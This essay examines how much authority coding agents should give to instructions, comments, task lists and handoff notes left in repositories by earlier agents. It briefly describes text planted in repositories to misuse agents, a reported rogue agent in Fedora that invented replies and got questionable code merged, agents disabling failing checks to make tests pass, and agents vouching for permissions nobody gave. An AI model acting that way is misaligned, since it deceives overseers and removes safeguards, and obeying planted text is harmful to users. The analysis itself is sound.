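# How much authority a coding agent should give to text left in a repository by an earlier agent

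## How text written by one coding agent reaches the next

A coding agent, such as the widely used Claude Code from Anthropic or Codex from OpenAI, is a language model running in a loop with tools that let it read, edit and execute code in a project. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent looks through the project, changes files, runs commands and reports back. Along the way it also writes prose, including code comments, descriptions of its changes, to-do lists and notes for the next agent that works on the project. That agent finds this text among the project's files, often with nothing to show who wrote it or at whose request. Some of it is phrased as orders, so the new agent has to decide whether to obey instructions that its own user never wrote and may never have seen.

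A coding agent combines a model and a harness. The *model* takes in text and produces text; it cannot open a file or run a test by itself. The *harness* is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs the tool calls it requests, and asks the user for approval when an action needs it. The machine-learning writer Raschka makes a similar distinction in *Components of A Coding Agent*, describing the agent as the decision-making loop that the model drives and the harness as the scaffolding that supplies context, tools and execution.

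Bolin (2026), who works on Codex at OpenAI, describes its agent loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness combines the user's request with other material into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a shell command that prints the project's README file. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message for the user without requesting another tool. Text the model receives from a tool call, such as the contents of that README, is *tool output*.

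All of this has to fit into the *context window*, the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one query, input and output together. The model keeps nothing between queries, and Codex resends the entire conversation each time. One reason the server doesn't hold the conversation, according to Bolin, is to accommodate customers who have opted out of data storage at OpenAI. So when an agent seems to remember that a test failed ten minutes ago, the test's output is still in its input.

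Each message in the input has a *role*, which indicates how much weight its content should have. Bolin lists four for Codex, from highest priority to lowest: system, developer, user and assistant. OpenAI's server controls the system message. Developer messages describe which files and network connections the agent's shell commands can reach, and include any standing instructions from the user's configuration file. User messages contain what the person types, and Codex adds the project's standing instructions and a note on the working directory. Assistant messages are the model's earlier replies. Tool output has none of these roles and comes back as a separate kind of item, tied to the call that produced it.

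The harness assigns these labels according to how a text reaches the model, regardless of who wrote it. Suppose an agent tells its user, "we should always run the linter before committing". Within that session the sentence has the assistant role, the lowest of the four. If the agent also writes it into the project's instruction file, the next Codex session receives it in the user role, alongside the person's own messages. If the agent writes it into a code comment, the next session receives it as tool output.

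A *session* is one conversation with its own context window. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a new session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones. A user can reopen an old session with its history, but in a new one the agent's only information about earlier work is what the harness loads, what the user mentions and what the agent reads. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early in the session. Anthropic therefore advises users to put lasting rules in a file.

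The user's request can be a small part of what the model receives. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a session with representative token counts. A request to fix a login bug takes up 45 tokens. The project's instruction file, which loads before the user types anything, takes up 1,800, and the agent's own notes from earlier sessions take up 680. Source files enter later, one at a time, as the agent opens them. Later in the session, the main agent starts a *subagent*, a helper with a separate context window, and writes it a task that takes the place of a user's prompt.

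### Where agents leave text

An *instruction file* is a file that the harness loads automatically as guidance for the agent. It is usually named AGENTS.md, an open format that many tools share, or CLAUDE.md, which is specific to Claude Code. Both people and agents write these files. According to Anthropic's documentation on memory, Claude Code's /init command has the agent examine the project and write a starting file with the build commands, test instructions and conventions it finds. A user can also ask the agent to add a rule to the file mid-session.

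Text that an agent writes in an instruction file is the most likely to reach the next agent. Claude Code loads the instruction files in the working directory and every directory above it at the start of each session, and it loads a file in a subdirectory once the agent reads or edits something there. According to ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How OpenAI Codex Works*, Codex places the contents of AGENTS.md above the user's message in the prompt. Products differ in the order of the prompt and the words they put around the file, but in both of these the new agent receives the file without asking for it.

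*Agent memory* means notes that an agent writes for its own later sessions and that the harness stores and reloads. Claude Code's version, which is on by default in local sessions, keeps a folder for each repository in the user's home directory, outside the repository. The agent decides what to save. The notes cover the user's preferences and corrections, ongoing work and decisions, and pointers to information elsewhere. The agent also saves things the user asks it to remember, such as always using one package manager over another, so memory can contain a user's actual request in the agent's words. At the start of a session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first. The agent opens separate files of detailed notes when it needs them. The folder stays on one machine, so a colleague's agent doesn't receive the notes.

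Some commit messages reach the next agent automatically. A commit is a saved set of changes in the version-control system git, with a message describing them. In the version of Claude Code that Anthropic documented in May 2026, the harness adds the current branch and recent commits to the end of the system prompt, which also holds Anthropic's own instructions for the agent. An earlier agent's description of its work can therefore appear in the same block as the vendor's rules. To see older messages, the agent has to run a command that prints the history.

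A code comment is a line in a source file that the computer skips when it runs the program. The next agent sees the comment only if it opens the file or a search across the project returns the line. The advantage over the instruction file is that a comment beside the payment code turns up when someone is working on that code and stays out of the way otherwise. However, an agent can change how the payment code behaves by editing another file and never see the comment.

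Task lists and plans are less uniform. Codex has a built-in tool that the model uses to update a plan as it works, but those updates are part of the conversation, so the plan carries over to a new session only if it is also saved in a project file, such as TODO.md. A *handoff note* is a file that an agent writes for its successor near the end of a session, recording what it did, what remains and what the user agreed to. Anthropic's list of what Claude Code loads at startup includes neither kind of file. The new agent gets them as tool output only if it opens them, perhaps because the user has told it to pick up where the last one stopped.

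One common way around this is to have the project's CLAUDE.md import the handoff note by its path. The harness then loads the note together with CLAUDE.md, so every session in that project starts with the note already in its context window. A sentence in CLAUDE.md asking the agent to read the note is less reliable because, as Anthropic points out for a similar case, the agent sees the file only if it decides to open it.

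### How common instruction files are

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) provides the best count so far of public GitHub repositories with an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in their top folder. On 16 October 2026, 6,006 of the 22,854 repositories in its census (26.3%) had at least one of these files. The census covers every repository that GitHub's search returned with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough gauge of popularity), a change within the previous 90 days and one of thirteen main programming languages, excluding archived projects and forks. The share with such a file rises with popularity, from 23.2% in the lowest tier of stars to 59.6% of the 89 most-starred repositories, and varies by language from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript.

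The census looks only at the top folder, so it misses instruction files further down. Adding the other formats on its list raises the share slightly, to 29.1%. The census records whether the files exist and what they contain, but not whether agents use them, and it has no figures for code comments, task files or handoff notes. About a sixth of the instruction sets carry the signature of a command like /init, one of several signs that an agent helped write them.

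Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates than Zarzycki in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*. They drew 1,000 repositories from a collection of pull requests (proposed changes) submitted by coding agents, half from the more popular projects and half from the less popular. They found an instruction file in 66.2% of the first group and 50.2% of the second. They counted two more formats than Zarzycki's main figure includes, but most of the gap probably comes from the choice of projects, since all of theirs had already received work from an agent. Their figures may be more relevant here, because an agent that finds text from an earlier agent is also working in such a project.

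The practice is also new. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests*, Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues (2025) found 838 CLAUDE.md files on GitHub, in 806 repositories, that were created between late February and mid-June 2025. Sixteen months later, Zarzycki counted 3,440 repositories with a CLAUDE.md in the top folder among popular, active projects alone. Since 18 September 2026, Claude Code has been able to read AGENTS.md directly when a project has no CLAUDE.md, and 2,566 of the repositories in the census have only AGENTS.md. A sentence that a Codex session adds to one of those files can now reach a Claude session without a person copying it.

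### Four lines in an invoicing service

In this invented but ordinary example, a small company runs a service that issues invoices and collects payments. Several agents have worked on its code over the past year, and the text they left includes these four lines.

| Line | Place | Text | How a new agent receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AGENTS.md, top folder | Store amounts as floating-point numbers. | Automatically, at the start of the session |
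| B | Comment in the payment code | Do not raise the retry limit above 3, the payment provider blocks us. | On opening the file, or in a search result |
| C | Task file | Next, drop the table invoices_old. | On opening the file, or in a search result |
| D | Handoff note | The user approved skipping the tests here. | On opening the file, or in a search result |

A user now starts a new session and asks the agent to add a refund endpoint, an address where other programs can send refund requests. The user's request is the *live instruction*, meaning what the user asks for in the current session.

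Line A enters the agent's context window before the request does, and it is out of date. Floating-point, the usual computer format for decimal numbers, stores most of them only approximately, so adding 0.1 and 0.2 yields 0.30000000000000004. Programmers therefore tend to keep money in whole cents, storing 19.99 as 1999. At some point somebody converted the service to cents without updating AGENTS.md. If the agent follows line A, it puts a refund of 19.99 into a field that now counts cents, and the customer gets back about 20 cents.

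The agent reads line B when it opens the payment code to see how the service calls its provider. Refund requests sometimes time out, and raising the retry limit would be a natural fix. Nothing in the repository except the comment explains how the provider handles repeated attempts, and the agent cannot safely test this.

Line C has nothing to do with refunds, but the agent may still come across it, because a search of the project for "invoice" returns it among dozens of other matches, without the heading it appeared under. Dropping a table deletes the table and all its data.

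The agent finds line D when it reads the handoff note to learn how far the payment work had got. "Here" could mean the whole payment module, or only the change the earlier agent was making that day. The user who gave the approval could be the person now asking for the refund endpoint, or a colleague who has since left. Perhaps nobody approved anything and the earlier agent misread a remark.

Earlier agents wrote all four lines, and the new agent has no record of the conversations behind them. It has to work out whose claim or instruction each line records, and what to do with it.

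## Commands, descriptions, warnings, tasks and reported permissions

Three of the four lines in the invoicing service are phrased as commands and the fourth, line D, as a statement of fact, but grammar is a poor guide to what the next agent should do with them. Hobbes (1651) observed in *Leviathan* that people use the words "do this" both to command and to advise, and that listeners tell the two apart by noticing who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion. Readers who cannot or will not look into those circumstances mistake advice for orders and orders for advice. A coding agent that opens an unfamiliar file is in the same position.

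Hobbes defines a command as an instruction that rests only on the will of the person who gives it. Counsel comes with reasons based on the benefit to the person who receives it. By that definition line B is counsel, because its author added the reason that the payment provider blocks the company. Lines A and C include no reason, so each could be an order or advice whose author left the reason out.

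### Authority and evidential weight

A text has *authority* for an agent when the agent has reason to act on it because of who issued it. It has *evidential weight* to the extent that it supports a belief, whether or not its author had any right to give orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) similarly distinguishes practical authorities, whose directives are reasons for action, from theoretical authorities, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, whose judgements are reasons for belief. For a coding agent, theoretical authority is a matter of evidential weight.

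Most theorists, according to the encyclopedia, hold that people have a reason to follow a legitimate authority's directive because of its source, whatever the directive requires. Philosophers call this feature of practical authority *content-independence*. Adams, in *In Defense of Content-Independence*, shows how to test for it by changing the content while keeping the source, and then changing the source while keeping the content. For example, a parent tells a child to go to bed. If the parent had told her to eat her peas instead, she would have an equally strong reason to do that. If a stranger had told her to go to bed, she would have no reason to obey, although she might have a reason to tell her parent about the stranger.

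The same test works on line B. If the comment came from an intern, or from an agent that nobody had asked for advice, the reason to keep the limit at 3 would still hold, provided that the payment provider really does block customers who retry too often. If the same author had instead written "Do not raise the retry limit above 3, I like small numbers," there would be no reason to follow the line unless the author had the right to set the limit. So line B may have no authority and still be the most useful sentence in the payment code, because an agent that ignores it could cut off the company's payments.

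Authority depends on the source of a text, and evidence can depend on the source as well as the content. Adams notes that reasons for belief can be content-independent, as with expertise and testimony: a good accountant's word counts for something on any accounting question she answers. But authority and evidence depend on different facts about the source. Authority depends on whether the author has the right to direct this work. Evidential weight depends on whether the author was in a position to know and tends to get such things right. A repository owner who hasn't opened the payment code in a year has the right to set the retry limit but may be a poor source on what the provider does. If an agent wrote a comment just after watching the provider reject a fourth attempt, the comment is good evidence of the provider's behavior, even though the agent has no right to set the limit.

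The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out an old dispute about how far to believe a witness one knows nothing about. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that people have a presumptive right to believe what others say unless something counts against it. A traveller who asks a passer-by for directions to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, which favours the non-reductionists. But someone who finds a notebook dropped by aliens, which reports in apparent English that tigers ate the aliens' friends, seems to need positive reasons to believe it, as reductionists hold.

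A comment from an earlier agent resembles both cases. The agent was working on this code and probably had a reason to mention the retry limit, much as the passer-by probably knows the street. But one traditional argument for the presumption, going back to the philosopher Thomas Reid, is that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, and we can't simply assume this of a language model. The reductionist demand therefore looks more sensible for text written by a model, and an agent can often meet it by considering what the earlier agent was reporting on. A model that has just run a command is probably fairly reliable about what the command printed, but likely less reliable about what a user meant by "fine, leave it for now".

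Authority, unlike evidence, can also change which of an agent's other reasons it should consider. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is roughly that people should accept someone's directives as binding if they would then act better on the reasons they already have than by relying on their own judgement. On his view, a directive also excludes some competing reasons from consideration, whereas an ordinary reason would only outweigh them. The exclusion has limits. In the encyclopedia's example, a manager's instruction can exclude an employee's thought that another activity would be more efficient, but not the thought that the assigned activity is dangerous.

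A rule to run the tests before committing fits this account well. The team may have adopted it after failures that the agent knows nothing about, and it excludes the most likely reasons for skipping the tests, such as that they are slow or the change looks trivial. It doesn't exclude other reasons, such as the discovery that the tests charge real credit cards. Quigley argues that Raz's own justification supports something weaker than exclusion, because an automatic habit of obeying that can be overridden is likely to lead to better outcomes than deference that shuts out other reasons. Quigley is writing about citizens and the state, but the habit seems a better model for coding agents too, because project rules go out of date and teams seldom remove them.

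### Five kinds of text

Most lines that agents leave behind fall into five kinds, each with its own standard of correctness. The table shows the four lines from the invoicing service, plus a rule.

| Kind | Example | The line is correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Run the tests before committing. | Someone with the right to set rules for the project set this one and still stands by it. |
| Description | Store amounts as floating-point numbers. (line A) | The code matches it today. |
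| Warning or prohibition | Do not raise the retry limit above 3, the payment provider blocks us. (line B) | The harm would follow, or someone with the right to forbid the action has forbidden it. |
| Task | Next, drop the table invoices_old. (line C) | Someone who can assign the work wants it done, and nobody has done it yet. |
| Report of a permission | The user approved skipping the tests here. (line D) | The user gave the approval, had the right to give it, and meant it to cover what the agent is about to do. |

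An agent can't confirm a rule by checking it against the code. If nobody has run the tests for a year, the project has been breaking its testing rule, but that doesn't show the rule is invalid. The agent can look for signs that somebody still wants it followed, such as an automated build that rejects any change with failing tests. An agent that follows an abandoned testing rule usually loses a few minutes, while one that ignores a rule the team still holds may hand over a broken refund endpoint or a change that reviewers send back.

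Descriptions are the easiest kind to check, because the evidence is in the same project. For line A, the agent can open the database definition, see that the amounts column holds whole numbers, and confirm from the test data that a price of 19.99 appears as 1999. This takes a minute and prevents the 20-cent refund. The harm from a false description depends on what the agent builds on it, so an outdated line about log messages matters much less than one about money.

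A warning predicts harm, but a prohibition such as "Do not put customer names in error messages" could simply be the repository owner's decision. Line B is worded as a prohibition but rests on a prediction. Raising the limit is the worst way to test that prediction, because it may bring on the block. The agent can more safely check the provider's published limits and the commit that introduced the comment. If neither helps, it can compare the two possible mistakes. If it heeds a false warning, some refunds time out and the user has to send them again. If it ignores a true one, the company may be unable to collect payments from anybody.

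Capital letters and words like CRITICAL add little to a warning. Hobbes called exhortation counsel "vehemently pressed", and said that those who exhort don't hold themselves to careful reasoning about consequences. Line B gives a reason, naming who reacts and how, which is far more useful to an agent than emphasis.

An agent can check whether a task has already been done and what doing it would break, but it can't tell from the code whether anyone wants it done. A search may show that no program reads invoices_old any more, but the company may still be keeping the table for its auditors. Dropping it is also the most harmful mistake the agent could make by following any of the four lines, because the data is gone unless there is a backup. The request for a refund endpoint gives the agent no reason to touch the table. Like the stranger's order to the child, line C can still be a reason to do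 something else. The agent can mention in its final message that an old task file contains an instruction to delete a table, and let the user decide.

Line D differs from the other three because it only reports a permission, which must come from somewhere else. The encyclopedia's article on authority describes consent as a power to change what others may do. If I agree to someone's use of my property, I give them a permission they didn't have before. Only the person with the right to agree can do this. An earlier agent that writes "the user approved" doesn't create a permission, and the sentence is at most evidence that a conversation took place. Whose approval would count is a separate question. The agent can ask the current user about the approval, and here it can also avoid the question by running the tests, which takes little effort. If it relies on the note and the note is wrong, the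 refund code may be used on a customer's money before it has been tested.

A single line often combines several of these kinds. "Do not edit the files in this folder, the build regenerates them" contains a command, a description of how the build works and an implied warning that edits will be overwritten. An agent can check the description by reading the build configuration. If the build no longer regenerates the files, the reason for the command no longer applies.

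### Commands that describe the code

Line A is the kind most likely to mislead an agent by its form. Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that instruction files describe the code in the form of commands. "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as an order, but it records how the code looked when somebody wrote the line. If the team later replaces print with a logging library, the description becomes false while the wording stays the same. Xu and Wu contrast such lines with "Run the tests before you commit", which is a rule, and suggest that developers train models to follow the rules and check the descriptions.

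One way to tell a rule from a description is to ask what should change when the line and the code disagree. Someone should fix the code if the line is a rule, and the line if it is a description. An agent that mistakes line A for a rule will see the integer amounts in the database as a violation and may start "correcting" them.

Xu and Wu give examples from two large projects. Supabase, a database software company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building user interfaces. For the next 13 days, its agent guidance file still listed version 18 and told agents to skip the patterns introduced in 19. That advice was sound only while the dashboard used version 18. In Codex's own repository, an AGENTS.md file told agents for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed. Changes to a repository can't make such a rule false, but they can remove what it applies to. The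 agent then has to find out whether the information moved to another document or the update is no longer required.

Outdated references are common in other projects too. Xu and Wu cite work by Treude and Baltes, who ran a consistency checker on 356 public repositories and found that the instruction files in 23.0% of them referred to code that no longer existed. Such a checker finds missing names, so it would not flag line A, in which every word still refers to something real.

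An agent can test whether an imperative line is really a description by asking whether its author would have written a different line if the code had been different. For files generated by a command like /init, the answer is almost always yes. The agent that ran the command saw print in several files and wrote "use print", though nobody had decided that the project should use it. Some lines in handwritten files probably arose the same way.

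This question doesn't settle every case, because the file may be more current than the code. Suppose the invoicing company decides to move from floating-point amounts to whole cents and records the decision in AGENTS.md on the first day, when nearly all the code still uses floating-point. An agent that opens the payment code will find that it disagrees with the file, as it would with line A. If the agent treats the new line as a false description, it will add more code in the format the team is trying to get rid of.

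The order of events usually separates the two situations. A line newer than the code it contradicts probably records a decision, and an older one probably records the past. The code can also help, because a project in the middle of a conversion tends to contain both formats, whereas one that finished converting long ago contains only one. Xu and Wu built their test projects the second way, with the existing code using one convention throughout and the instruction file asking for another. That pattern is a reason to follow the code, although the agents they tested mostly followed the file.

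Other lines are rules that contain a description. "Run the tests with `make test` before committing" implies that `make test` exists and runs the tests. If the command fails because someone renamed it, the description is wrong, but the agent should still follow the rule by finding out how the project now runs its tests and running them before committing.

### Restrictions and permissions

An agent can't always verify a line, because the user may be away and the project's history may consist of commit messages like "fix". It needs a default for such lines, and there is a good argument for deferring more to restrictions than to permissions.

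The argument starts from what the agent would do without the line. Under English law, a citizen may do anything the law doesn't forbid, while a public body may do only what the law allows. A coding agent needs both defaults. Within the user's request, it can do anything that isn't forbidden, such as editing the files a refund endpoint requires. It needs someone's permission for actions such as deleting data or skipping checks.

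A false restriction makes the agent skip an ordinary step it would otherwise have taken, and it can usually still take that step once the user explains that the restriction is out of date. A false permission can do more lasting harm, because a permission matters only when the agent would otherwise have held back. It makes the agent take a step it had some reason to avoid, such as dropping a table or paying the wrong customer, and explaining the mistake afterwards doesn't recover the data or the money.

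Permissions also tend to be given for a particular occasion. If someone did approve skipping the tests, they probably had a specific change in mind. Line B depends on how the provider treats its customers, which can also change, but not because a developer has finished a piece of work.

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that honouring a false restriction does little harm. One unnecessary restriction may do little, but agents add them easily, and an agent that honours all of them will keep working around code it could have edited. This leaves the project with copied modules and special cases that few people trace back to an old comment. Such harm is also harder to notice than an accident like a dropped table, which leads to an investigation. A user who gets a clumsier feature because of an outdated comment may never learn why.

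A stale prohibition can block a whole task. Suppose the user has asked for refunds in euros, which requires a change to the currency module, but the top of that module carries the comment "Do not modify, migration in progress". The comment includes a reason, so the agent can check whether that reason still holds. If the history shows that the migration ended eleven months ago and no migration code remains, the warning no longer applies. The agent can then make the change and say in its report that it did so and why.

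If the agent finds no sign either way, it can ask the user in one message. If nobody is there to answer, it can build the parts of the refund endpoint that leave the module alone and describe what is missing. Deferring to a restriction here means checking before acting, and choosing the recoverable option if the check doesn't settle the question. This is close to the habit that Quigley prefers to exclusion, because the agent can set the restriction aside when it finds good reason to.

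### Prohibitions that remove a safeguard

The grammar of an instruction can be misleading about its effect. "Never run the tests" is a prohibition, so a default based on grammar would have the agent comply, but complying lets untested code into the project, as does line D, which is a permission. "Always ask before deleting anything" is a positive instruction, but it restricts the agent more than most prohibitions do.

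How much an agent defers to a line should depend on the line's effect. The agent can judge this by comparing what it would do if it complied with what it would do if the line were not there. If complying leads to an action that is harder to undo, or skips a check the agent would otherwise make, the line works as a permission, whatever its grammar, and should be scrutinised as one. If complying makes the agent more cautious, the line works as a restriction and the more generous default applies. An agent that sorts lines by grammar can also be misled. Someone who plants text in a repository to misuse the agent can rewrite "you may skip the security scan" as "never run the security scan", and the agent will defer to the second version.

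The effect of a line such as "never run the tests" may depend on facts the line leaves out. The earlier agent may have written it because the tests take forty minutes, in which case following it gives up a safeguard to save time. Or the tests may connect to the real payment provider and charge real cards, in which case running them is dangerous and the line is a sound warning. Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that one should hold back where harm is possible and the science is unsettled, object that holding back can be harmful too, so the principle can also count against holding back. Similarly, a general preference for caution doesn't settle whether to follow this line until the agent knows what the tests do.

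The agent can often find out without running anything, by reading the test configuration to see which database and payment account the tests use. If that is unclear, it can follow the line's instruction not to run the test suite without relying on its permission to present the work as finished without testing it. The agent can tell the user plainly that the refund endpoint is untested. The user can then run the tests or explain the line before the code goes any further.

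A serious objection to sorting lines by effect is that effect is a matter of judgement, while anyone can read a line's grammar. An agent that wants to get on with its task could persuade itself that an inconvenient restriction is really a permission. Most of this objection is answered if sorting by effect should only move an agent towards the more careful course. An agent that uses it to justify a deletion or a skipped check is giving itself permission. Sorting by effect can justify running harmless tests in spite of "never run the tests", but not raising the retry limit in spite of line B.

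### Chesterton's fence

In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagines a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer tells him to find out what the fence was for, after which he may be allowed to destroy it. Programmers call this principle *Chesterton's fence* and apply it to code that looks pointless, such as a half-second delay before a payment request. Someone may have added the delay after an incident that nobody wrote down.

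Chesterton's principle explicitly assumes that whoever built a fence had some reason to think it would do somebody good. That is usually true of human work, even if the reason was poor, but it is much less certain for text and code written by a model. A model has seen many examples of programmers putting delays before network calls and writing "do not change" above fragile functions, and it can produce another because it suits the surrounding code. The earlier agent may have added a delay without ever having seen a request fail.

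A person who left a restriction in a repository may be available to explain it. An earlier agent usually isn't, because its session has ended and the model behind the next session has no memory of it. If nobody could remove an agent's restriction without first finding the reason for it, restrictions that never had a reason would be permanent, and agents' accidental choices would be better protected than people's deliberate ones.

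Agents still shouldn't remove such things freely. The half-second delay may have had no purpose when an agent added it, but a colleague may since have written code that depends on it. So for agent-written code, it is more useful to know what depends on the code now than what its author intended. The agent can look for callers, remove the delay in a separate copy of the project and run the tests there. If the user's task has nothing to do with the delay, the agent can skip these checks and leave it in place.

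"This check is disabled on purpose" is the hardest case because the comment protects a missing safeguard. Suppose it sits above a line that switches off signature verification, the step that confirms that incoming payment messages come from the provider. Though phrased as a description, the comment discourages the next agent from turning the check back on and encourages it to accept that the check is off. The principle of Chesterton's fence supports caution about turning the check back on, since the provider's test system may send unsigned messages, and switching the check on without warning could stop the service from receiving them. But the principle doesn't support accepting that the check is off, and it gives the agent no reason to disable verification anywhere else.

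The words "on purpose" are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a user once told an agent to make the failing tests pass, the agent could have switched off whatever was failing and truthfully written that it did so on purpose, even if the purpose was only to finish that session's work. An agent adding the refund endpoint can leave the existing line unchanged and verify signatures in the new code. It should also tell the user that the old endpoint accepts payment messages from anyone, because the user may not know.

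## For whom the text speaks: the user, the repository owner or no one

An agent can check a description against the code, but a rule, task or reported permission is correct only if someone with the right to decide backs it. An earlier agent had no such right, so if it wrote the line, the new agent has to look elsewhere for a person who backs it.

A *principal* is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent should act on. The user is clearly one. The *repository owner*, the person, team or project with the right to decide which changes to merge (accept into the project's main copy), may be another. At the invoicing company, the user works for the owner, and the two mostly want the same thing. In an open-source project, the user may be a stranger who found a bug and sent an agent to fix it.

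A line written by an agent could speak for no one, because a model produced it. It could also speak for the repository owner, who let it into the project, or for the user, who started an agent there and presumably wants that agent to follow the project's files. Each answer is partly right, and the law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others, helps to show which part of each is right.

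### No one

The argument for "no one" is that only people and organisations with standing to direct the work have authority. A model has no such standing, so the text it writes during a session has no authority. Saving that text in a repository doesn't give it any, however strong it is as evidence.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives no authority to assistant messages, which are the model's own output, or to tool messages. The model should ignore instructions in these messages unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to them. It also shouldn't let its own earlier messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles.

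If saving a text added authority, an agent could raise its own standing by writing to a file. Codex does give a remark a higher role once the agent has saved it in AGENTS.md, but on the "no one" view this is only a side effect of how the file is delivered. Following this view also keeps guesses from becoming rules. Otherwise, one agent might write that the team seems to avoid outside libraries, a second might shorten this to "No outside libraries", and a third might rewrite a working feature to comply.

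Text often has authority even though its writer has none. When a manager signs a memo that an assistant drafted, the staff follow it, although the assistant couldn't have ordered them to do anything. Likewise, if a user tells an agent to add a rule about which package manager to use, the rule is the user's even though the agent chose the words.

Someone who thinks an agent's text speaks for no one can reply that the authority in these cases lies in the signature or the request, and that the text only records it. This seems right, but it makes the claim much weaker. The claim now covers only text that no person has acted on, and we still need to know what a person has to do to give the text authority.

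Another view is that an agent is only a tool, so everything it writes belongs to the person using it. The contributing guide for systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, treats AI tools like sed and awk, two old text-processing programs, and expects contributors to own everything they submit. This works well for responsibility, since somebody has to answer for the code, but less well for authority, because an agent adds ideas its user never had. A developer who asked for a fix to some failing payments didn't necessarily ask for a comment that forbids everyone else to raise the retry limit, and may not know the comment exists.

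### The owner

Text written by an agent speaks for the repository owner once the owner, or someone the owner trusts with the job, merges it into the main copy. Nothing enters the main copy any other way. The owner has the right to set the project's rules, and a person who approves a text knowing what it says makes it their own, which is called *adoption*.

The repository owner's approval explains why a team can follow its AGENTS.md without asking who typed which line. But it doesn't cover a lot of other text, including Claude Code's memory folder, which is outside the repository, and anything the owner has never approved, such as an uncommitted handoff note on somebody's laptop or a task file on an unmerged branch.

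The weak premise is that the owner knows what the text says. A close legal equivalent to adoption is *ratification*, which the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the US rules, describes as accepting afterwards something that another person did on one's behalf. A ratified act has the same effect as one authorised in advance. But ratification doesn't bind people who didn't know the material facts, unless they were aware of their ignorance and ratified the act anyway. A court may infer that they took this risk if what they knew would have led a reasonable person to investigate further.

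Maintainers sometimes merge changes without knowing who is asking for them or why. In May 2026, according to Tux Machines' *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), a developer of the Linux distribution Fedora found that an apparently rogue agent had been reassigning bug reports and inventing replies to them. It had also persuaded maintainers to merge questionable code into Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. The maintainers approved the code, but they were presumably mistaken about who was asking and why.

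Careful reviewers miss things too. AI Productivity, a news site, reports that the systemd maintainer Luca Boccassi once introduced a bug that four core maintainers missed in review, even though they were looking for bugs. A sentence in a documentation file can probably get through more easily, because reviewers rarely examine it as an instruction to future agents.

An owner who merges without reading has arguably accepted the risk, as in the law of ratification. That is a good reason for the owner to bear the loss when something goes wrong, but it doesn't establish what the owner wants, which is what the next agent needs to know. A company can be entirely to blame for a wrong line in its AGENTS.md and still not want anyone to follow it.

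The legal rule on ratification also applies to whole transactions, so nobody can ratify the good half of a deal and reject the rest. A merge likewise accepts a whole pull request, but the next agent usually needs to decide how much authority one sentence in it has. A reviewer who accepts forty changed files because the new invoice export works has hardly endorsed every comment in them as a rule for the project. Approval is better evidence of endorsement when the sentence is in AGENTS.md, because anyone who approves a change to that file has reason to know that the words will direct later agents. Approving a change to the payment code is mostly a judgement about the code.

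### The user

The third answer is that the text gets its authority from the user's request. Users can't list every convention in every request, and someone who asks for a refund endpoint presumably wants one that fits in with the rest of the project. Their request therefore includes an unstated instruction to follow the project's files. Similarly, a tenant who hires an electrician doesn't have to mention the building's rules about shutting off the power. When a principal gives another source authority without saying so, that is *implicit delegation*, and OpenAI's rules allow for it.

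The Restatement's account of *actual authority* supports this reading. A legal agent may do what the principal has asked and whatever is necessary or incidental to it, as the agent reasonably understands the principal's wishes. Running the tests before committing a refund endpoint falls within that authority, but dropping the table in line C doesn't.

Delegation also explains why an agent should give weight to the rules of a repository owner it doesn't work for. The owner's approval makes a rule the project's rule, and the user's request gives the agent a reason to follow it.

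But the user may never have opened the files. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar project and starts an agent in its folder to ask whether it is safe to run surely doesn't mean to give the project's author any authority. Churchill (2026), in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*, argues that an instruction file from a repository you didn't write is untrusted input, like a web page or an email, no matter how official it looks.

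The best reply is that users delegate decisions about how the work is done but keep their authority over what the agent may do. Churchill's company, Workloft, has a similar policy. Its agents may follow harmless guidance in a downloaded project's AGENTS.md, but the file can't expand their permissions. So an agent can follow a line about indentation in a stranger's project, but not one telling it to run an installation script without asking. A user who wants a safety check has delegated nothing, because the agent is there to examine the files.

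A second limit is the earlier agent's own authority. Under the Restatement, a legal agent may appoint a subagent only with the principal's authority. The agent that wrote line C was working on a task for a user, but that doesn't mean it could assign work to its successors. If the user had said, "Write down the remaining steps and we'll continue tomorrow," the agent would have had permission to write a task list, and the next agent could treat the list as the user's plan. Similarly, an agent that the user allowed to delete test data for one afternoon can't pass on that permission by writing "deleting test data is fine" in a file.

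### An agent's word for its own permission

A person can sometimes bind a company without actual authority if they have *apparent authority*. If a company gives someone the title of purchasing manager and pays the invoices for what they order, a supplier can reasonably assume that the next order is good, even if the company has privately told the manager to stop buying. According to the Restatement, the supplier's belief must be reasonable and traceable to something the principal, here the company, said or did. The manager's own assurance that "I'm allowed to sign this" isn't enough.

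Line D, "The user approved skipping the tests here", is such an assurance. The earlier agent is vouching for a permission that benefits its own work, and nothing in the note comes from the user. A fuller note, such as "The user explicitly and repeatedly approved skipping the tests on 4 March", would still come entirely from the agent.

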